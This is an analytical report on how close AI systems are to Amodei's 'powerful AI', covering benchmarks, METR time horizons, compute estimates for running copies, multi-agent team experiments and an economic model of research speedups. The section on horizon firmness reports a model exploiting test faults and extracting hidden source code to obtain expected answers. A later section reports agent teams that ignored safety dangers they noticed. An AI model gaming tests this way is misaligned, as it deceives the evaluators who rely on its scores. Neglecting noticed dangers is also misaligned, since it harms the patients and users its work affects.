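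In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulations of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Both had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor does, instead of reading a finished summary. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 85 percent of the cases correctly, compared with about 20 percent for the physicians, who were not allowed reference materials.

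The test conditions favoured the system. A hospital would refer a case like those in the journal to specialists, who could also look things up, so the doctors' 20 percent understates the best that medicine can do. The test also didn't require anyone to examine a frightened patient or notice a symptom that the case's author had left out.

Amodei expects powerful AI to run research, which includes deciding what is worth trying. The evidence on that ability is less favourable to AI. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.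 If a system can prove almost anything but can't judge which questions are worth asking, people still have to choose them, as Amodei said they would in a world of a hundred AlphaFolds.

### The skills of a remote worker

A remote worker has to operate unfamiliar software, make sense of messy files and deliver something a client can use. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests the first skill by giving a system a desktop computer and tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. Students unfamiliar with the tasks completed about 72 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75 percent on a revised version of the test. Short tasks in ordinary software are therefore no longer much of an obstacle, although students are a low standard when the definition of powerful AI refers to the most capable humans.

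Two tests from autumn 2025 show how much AI's results depend on the kind of work tested. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model of the time equalled or beat the expert in just under 48 percent of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, used 240 complete projects from freelance markets, in fields including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them.

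Models of the same generation took both tests, so the difference in scores must come mostly from the tests. GDPval supplied the necessary files and a clear request. A freelance project could fail because of one corrupted file or one wall missing from a floor plan. Both scores are now far out of date. Only about six months later, OpenAI reported 83 percent on GDPval for GPT-5.4.

The most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks from its own employees' work. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks are a narrow sample of the work done across the economy. But its standard is that of an ordinary competent colleague,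 well below Amodei's.

OpenAI has measured something similar on a larger scale among its own researchers. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at complex programming of the software that runs models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

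### Time horizons

Amodei's definition requires a system to work alone for hours, days or weeks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of this ability, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not the AI's running time, which is usually several times shorter.

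To estimate it, METR first pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally METR fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

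Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80 percent and solving for the task length gives

$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it is a tenth. The figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data fall within about that range:

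| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

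Newer models have since overtaken all of these. By April METR was also running out of hard tasks. The suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more and only five took 16 or more. METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

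Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so on tasks of this kind AI has reached the lower end of Amodei's "days or weeks", but only at a 50 percent success rate, which few employers would accept. If the ratios in the table still hold, the horizon at 80 percent success is between three and seven hours, less than a working day. At the current pace of doubling, it would take six to twelve months to reach 27 hours.

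A model's success rate also varies among tasks as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks fell into which group could get much more out of the model than its average success rate suggests.

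### How firm the horizons are

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. In its March analysis, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real record. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few careless failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too flat, and a flat curve stays high for long tasks. Extending that curve to 99 percent success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for a model that could often do a day's work. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, partly because they would be so sensitive to choices like this.

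The human times are also rough. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty and found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The trend is therefore more reliable than the 27-hour figure, because if every task were half as long as METR thinks, each horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same.

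Cheating causes larger errors. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. An employer would not trust someone who behaved like this with a week of unsupervised work, so counting cheating as failure is closest to what Amodei's definition requires.

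### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. A poor result can therefore mean that testers chose the wrong set-up, so any claim that AI can't do something should specify the set-up. A good result can also mislead, because a company can spend months tuning the software for one benchmark, and that tuning won't help a customer with a different problem.

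Nearly all the strongest results also come from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can automatically reward correct answers during training, and at test time an agent can see when an attempt fails and try again. METR says that its own tasks are much cleaner than real work and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The first horizon data, from 2025, already showed this effect. No model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out.

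In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two sets of estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. One set comes from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of agents. Naam and others extrapolated the other from Epoch's capability index. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably handle only tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

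The extrapolation is easy to criticize because it puts the frontier at 26.7 hours in September, and METR has measured horizons that long only at 50 percent success. Most of Naam's point still holds, because a more cautious figure of three to seven hours is at least 15 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the gap probably comes from the tasks rather than the models. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, which a benchmark would exclude, and they don't write down much of what they know about their projects for the agent. A new employee would also lack this knowledge at first, but would learn it over the following months.

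The human baselines are mostly weak, which makes AI look better by comparison. METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that someone who knows the project would be faster. The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists, and the people in OSWorld were students. Only the mathematics comparison here measures AI against people near the top of their field.

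The systems that outsiders can test are also not the best ones. Mowshowitz wrote *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* about a model that the public could not use until September, and Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude. In observations dated 23 September, almost seven weeks before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Public test scores therefore tend to understate what the companies' best systems can do.

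An overall verdict is difficult because the mathematical results come largely from internal models, while the disappointing results on real work come partly from public ones. Amodei's definition requires one system with all the properties at once. An unreleased model may already do much better at Epoch's tasks, but nobody outside the companies has shown this.

The table below applies the definition as Amodei wrote it, with leading experts as the standard. It leaves out speed, the number of copies and how well they cooperate, which depend on hardware and organisation as well as skill.

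| Property | Best evidence | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in mathematics | Riemann hypothesis proved; 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months (djbinder) | Met |
| Expertise in most other fields | Diagnosis about 85% against 20% for generalist physicians without reference materials (2025); newest models only "borderline above the bar" at designing tests for METR | Partly met |
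| A remote worker's full range of skills | Above the student baseline on short computer tasks; none of six models met Epoch's employee standard (Hong) | Partly met |
| Autonomy for days or weeks | Horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on checkable tasks (Kinniment and colleagues); probably three to seven hours at 80% | Partly met |
| Control of robots and laboratory equipment | None of these tests covers it | Not shown |
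| All of these in one system | Results come from different models, some of them unreleased | Not shown |

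## How many copies could run, how fast, and what many copies add

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires that the computers used to train a model can run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Simple arithmetic suggests that the largest clusters of late 2026 could run millions of copies on short tasks at 10 times human speed. It is more doubtful that they could run that many on long tasks or at higher speeds. It is also unclear how much a million copies could achieve together, because some jobs can't be divided into a million parts and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

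### Counting the copies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. The number of copies a cluster can run is therefore

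$$\text{copies} = \frac{C \times u}{2N \times v}$$

Here $C$ is the cluster's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (the utilisation), $N$ is the number of active parameters, and $v$ is how many tokens each copy produces per second.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest clusters in the world. Epoch AI estimates that by 1 November 2026 it had the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The site's peak is therefore about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second.

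Model size is harder to pin down, because the leading companies don't publish it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters and utilisation at 5 to 30 percent. It also takes human thinking speed to be 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is about 8 tokens per second, so a copy at ten times human speed produces about 83. With 100 billion active parameters and 10 percent utilisation, the sum is

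$$\frac{2 \times 10^{21} \times 0.1}{2 \times 10^{11} \times 83} \approx 12 \text{ million copies}$$

The site's computers draw about 824 megawatts, slightly more than San Diego's average electricity use, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is less than 70 watts for each of 12 million copies.

Other assumptions give very different numbers:

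| Active parameters | Utilisation | Copies at 10 times human speed | Copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 30% | 73 million | 7.3 million |
| 100 billion | 10% | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| 300 billion | 10% | 4 million | 400,000 |
| 300 billion | 5% | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 600,000 | 60,000 |

At ten times human speed, the claim of "millions" of copies holds across Epoch's whole range for GPT-5. At 100 times, it holds only for small or efficiently run models. The number of copies also scales with the size of the cluster, so a company that trained its model on a quarter of the site could run a quarter as many copies on that hardware.

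Commercial models are slower than either speed. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), leading models delivered roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second to each user in May. That is about four to seven times human thinking speed. A provider can increase the speed by serving fewer users on each rack of chips, but then each token costs more.

### Memory and long contexts

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips also spend time moving data. To write each token, they fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of stored results for all the session's text so far. Hundreds of sessions can share one fetch of the weights, but each needs its own cache. Epoch AI calculates that the cache for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (32 billion active), takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which a long programming session can easily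 exceed, it would take about 4.5 gigabytes.

Epoch estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce with this model. Abilene has roughly a tenth of their combined computing power, which suggests these figures for the one site:

| Text in each request | All 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | A tenth of that | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
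|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 2 billion | 57 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 600 million | 17 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 50 million | 1.4 million |

Going from short requests to long ones cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40. The 35 tokens per second in the table is only about four times human speed. At ten times human speed, at most 600,000 copies could run on the longest requests. Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the leading American models.

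Epoch's method probably overstates this penalty for agents, because it treats each request as a single exchange in which the model reads everything from scratch. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of that rereading. Developers can also have agents summarise old material and drop the rest. Still, the estimate of "millions" is much more reliable for copies that each handle a small, self-contained task than for copies that each keep a month-long project in context.

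### From copies to workers

A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person doesn't necessarily do ten times the work, because it may use more tokens on the same task. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, whereas a person thinking for an hour gets through about 30,000. At that rate, 12 million copies at ten times human speed would match somewhere between 4 million and 36 million people working at once, rather than 120 million, though the copies would also work through the night.

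Epoch combined both ways of counting and estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI could have deployed about 7 million digital workers on the tasks its models could do. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

Before clusters of this size existed, people estimating how many copies could run had to guess the size of a future training run. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could get 1.8 million years of human-speed work from its computing power, with each copy working about five times as fast as a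 person. Analysts can now estimate the hardware from satellite images and power permits, so the main unknowns are the size of the models and how many tokens they need for useful work.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the number of copies it could run more than triples each year if models stay the same size. But companies can't devote all of these chips to one project while customers are paying for them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, but that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold.

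### What copying gives that hiring does not

A company that wants a thousand more chemists has to find people who have spent a decade learning chemistry and persuade them to join. If it has a model that can do the same work, it needs only enough chips to run a thousand copies. It pays for the training once, every copy starts with all of the model's skills, and the company can shut copies down when it no longer needs them, without redundancy pay.

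OpenAI reassigned and upgraded AI agents during its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned groups of agents to several famous problems on 1 September. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, they switched the agents to it, which a human research institute couldn't do with its staff.

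Copies don't automatically share what they learn on the job. One copy's discovery stays in its own session until someone passes on its notes or trains the lesson into the model's weights. Epoch AI points out that if companies do this well, millions of copies could pool their experience and learn far faster than people do. But copying spreads weaknesses as well as skills. If the model is wrong about how a certain protein folds, every copy working as a chemist starts with the same mistake.

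### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps in a job have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a fixed job:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the job that workers can do at the same time, and $s$ is the number of workers. If $p$ is 95 percent, 20 workers finish about ten times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers finish 19.6 times as fast. Even a million workers can't reach 20 times, because the other 5 percent of the job still takes as long as it would with one worker.

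Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law by giving teams of up to five agents programming jobs with twenty parts each. Teams gained most when eighteen of the parts were independent, and almost nothing when sixteen depended on one another. Even on the most divisible jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the law's limit. The researchers had assigned the parts in advance, so the agents didn't have to divide up the work themselves.

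Amdahl's law applies when everyone works on the same fixed job. A million copies could instead form 10,000 teams of 100, each working on a different problem, and biology has many such problems. Fast copies would also shorten the steps that have to happen in order. If each copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the 5 percent of the work that must be done in order takes a fiftieth of the time, and the whole job could finish up to 1,000 times faster. That works only if those steps consist of thinking. Cells would grow no faster, which limits how much research as a whole could speed up.

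### Duplicated effort

Having many problems to choose from helps less if the copies keep trying the same ideas. Growth economists represent duplicated effort by raising the number of researchers, $L$, to a power $\lambda$ below one:

$$\text{effective research} = L^{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a million researchers achieve 1,000 times as much as one. If it is 0.75, they achieve about 32,000 times as much. An exponent estimated from human researchers might not apply to AI. Copies could duplicate more of each other's work because they start with identical weights, or less because a single coordinator could track what all of them are trying.

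An experiment from November gives some idea of how fast the returns fall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, had about 100 agents work separately on the same task for 12 hours and kept the best result. They used 12 tasks, including writing fast code for chips and formalising mathematics. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of $N$ attempts beats the average attempt by about

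$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Going from 100 attempts to a million less than doubles this gain. In the experiment, the first 50 agents already delivered at least 81 percent of the improvement that 100 agents brought.

Repeated attempts help far more when a problem has a rare solution that a computer can recognise. Suppose each independent attempt at a theorem has one chance in 100,000 of success. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a million copies trying once each will almost certainly produce at least one proof. This is one reason to expect many copies to be more useful in mathematics than in, say, writing novels.

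### Correlated errors

When no computer can check the answer, copies could vote on it. Voting cancels out errors that differ from voter to voter, but not errors that all the voters share. The formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to teams of AI agents converts $n$ voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

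Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. At a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent voters. Even a million copies are equivalent to only about five, because the equivalent number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 in this case.

Most measured correlations between models' errors are higher than 0.2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Human annotators share errors too,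 and Kohli estimated that their votes were equivalent to only about four to six independent ones.

A panel of copies of one model should judge worse than a panel of different models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of copies would provide less information than two independent judges. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, which suggests that models converge on the same mistakes as they improve.

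Letting the copies talk to each other doesn't necessarily help. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions, and the answers from 30 agents were no more varied than those from one. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised this limit. They mostly used small open models, so the exact numbers may not apply to the best systems.

All of this limits how much the copies' judgement can be trusted, but not how much work they can do. A million copies can still write a million different programs, and a proof that passes a computer check is correct no matter how many copies failed to find it. But for decisions such as which drug to test first, a million copies voting in favour would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

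### Experiments with teams of agents

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, the best team structure scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the item in three steps, while a team used its budget on messages about who would check the inventory. Because the budget was fixed, the experiment shows when splitting work is efficient, but it doesn't rule out gains from adding more computing power.

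Wang and colleagues did add more agents, and found that the arrangement mattered as much as the number. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with scores 27 percent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where it was tested, and on those tasks the single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Agents within a team shared discoveries on a forum and had no manager. Adding one to assign the work lowered their scores.

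How much extra agents help also depends on the kind of work they do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a strong lead agent worked with 2 to 16 cheaper ones. When the helpers were used for planning, the gain over a single agent rose from 3.2 percent with two helpers to 7.1 percent with sixteen. Adding helpers to write or check the code stopped helping after four.

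Teams of AI agents do worse when their members serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents together achieved 30 percent, even though they could message one another. Many agents never acted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen.

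Better organisation fixed much of this. Claude teams of four and eight beat the single agent once they had a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, though the largest teams still didn't. In the study's fully booked clinic setting, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate at fitting in urgent patients from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. Amodei imagines copies cooperating on shared projects, which should be easier than negotiating over a budget. But once millions of copies work for different companies and people, many of them will face the harder task of negotiating with each other.

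A shared goal doesn't guarantee good results either. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one test, a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on a preview of Claude Mythos, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had to weigh catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. The team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between team and single agent was only 3 points for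 the same model.

On the sepsis task, most of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each agent did its own part, but fewer tested the finished system, and those that noticed a danger more often ignored it or left it to another agent. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Human organisations do much the same, so large groups of copies may need institutions as well as talent.

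OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is the most impressive evidence that thousands of copies can work together. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI reports that these agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens per second for each agent, or five times human thinking speed. A person thinking for eight hours every day would need nearly 1,500 years to produce as many tokens.

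OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means $1 million to $9 million, each agent cost roughly $1 to $10 an hour. At that rate, a million agents would cost $10 billion to $90 billion a year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the whole Abilene site cost about $31 billion.

OpenAI's researchers helped organise the agents by dividing them into groups, encouraging the groups to try different approaches, and using the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect and share the best ideas. The arrangement that worked best for Wang and colleagues also had separate teams exploring in parallel, but on a far smaller scale. OpenAI says its groups varied in size, but its account doesn't give results for smaller groups on Navier–Stokes, so it is hard to tell whether 1,000 agents would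 have been enough.

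## Models of research: how much faster discovery becomes when intelligence is abundant

Even if millions of AI copies cooperated perfectly, they could speed up a field only to the extent that a shortage of thinking slows it down. Amodei guesses that biology could go about ten times faster. A 2025 economic model of research suggests that a gain of this size requires AI to take over more than half of the tasks human researchers now do, however good it becomes at the rest. That is much easier to imagine in mathematics than in drug development, where much of the work is waiting for living things to respond.

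### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five factors that can hold up a project no matter how intelligent the people or machines behind it are:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
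- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny measurement errors grow so quickly that vastly more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back technologies that work, as Amodei thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and engineers can pack only so many transistors onto a chip before they become unreliable.

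He regards physical laws as absolute limits but expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time. Researchers might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, build a bigger accelerator, or help a government simplify its rules for clinical trials. The marginal return to intelligence in a field could therefore be low at first and rise later.

The list is useful for guessing which fields AI will speed up most, but not by how much. Someone could use it to defend a gain of 20 percent as easily as one of 1,000 percent.

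### The case for biology

Amodei bases his factor of ten on the view that too few talented people are looking for biology's major discoveries. He adds that successful projects are often cheap side projects that few people believed in, so money is not the main constraint. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because experiments take time and researchers need several rounds of them. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

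His main example of a late discovery, CRISPR, is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but several groups realised only in 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. To see the match, they needed databases of viral DNA that barely existed in 1987. Turning the suspected immune system into a gene-editing tool took about seven more years. Much of the 25-year delay was therefore a wait for data, which a genius in 1990 could have done little to shorten.

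The other evidence is ambiguous too. Scientists who make several big discoveries tend to be talented, but after the first one they also attract the best students and equipment. And people remember the cheap side projects that worked and forget the far larger number that didn't.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that the speed of experiments is probably biology's biggest bottleneck. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a plant gene put into the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein, so they have to test it. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, can take a week. Even with a million brilliant ideas, researchers would wait a long time for the laboratory space to test them.

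Amodei answers that powerful AI would run the experiments too. That is fair, but the pace of discovery would then depend on how much of a biologist's work AI could take over and how much the rest would slow research down.

### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a model to answer that question. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), he borrows Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and calculates those returns from three features of a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

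Let $Z$ be whatever a field is trying to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. Its rate of progress is

$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

The model places the field's tasks on a line from 0 to 1, and $r(j)$ is how much of task $j$ gets done. The expression in brackets averages $r(j)$ over all the tasks, and $\theta$ determines the kind of average. The constant $\zeta$ sets the scale, and $\phi$ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

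When $\theta$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another. As $\theta$ falls, the weakest tasks matter more. At −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and at minus infinity the weakest task alone determines the result. Economists call tasks that hold back all the others "weak links" or "bottlenecks".

Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, imagines researchers who have a productivity of 1 at every task and then become infinitely productive at half of them. Their ordinary average productivity becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2 because the other half of the tasks become a bottleneck.

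To get from averages to rates of progress, Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it as well as possible between people and machines. If $\theta$ is −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}\,s+\rho(1-s)\right]^{-2}$$

Here $s$ is the share of spending that goes on machines today, $\gamma$ is the share of tasks that machines already do, $\lambda$ is how many times more productive the machines become, and $\rho$ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. In Jones's example, $s$ is one third, which roughly matches official figures for the share of research spending that isn't wages, and $\gamma$ is one half.

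If the machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, $\rho$ is 1, the first term disappears, and progress speeds up by a factor of $(2/3)^{-2}$, or 2.25. The exponent is 2 because there are two separate gains, each a factor of 1.5. The machines' tasks no longer slow the work, and the laboratory can spend the third of its budget that used to go to machines on the tasks humans still do.

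Even a 2.25-fold gain is optimistic, because the non-wage third also pays for buildings, chemicals and microscopes. If AI performs only half of these tasks, the gain is $(5/6)^{-2}$, or 1.44-fold.

### The threshold for a tenfold gain

The numbers change greatly when AI takes over human tasks as well. If its productivity is unlimited, the formula reduces to $(2\rho/3)^{-2}$. Setting this equal to ten gives

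$$\rho = \frac{3}{2\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.474$$

People can therefore keep at most 47 percent of their present tasks, and AI has to take over about 53 percent. Below that threshold, no amount of intelligence produces a tenfold gain. The table shows how much faster progress becomes at different levels of automation and machine productivity:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
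|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

A field gains far more from AI that can do most tasks fairly well than from AI that does half of them perfectly. Running millions of fast, cheap copies makes machines more productive, but it doesn't by itself widen the range of tasks they can do. Jones concludes that if $\theta$ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, powerful AI will not make progress ten times faster.

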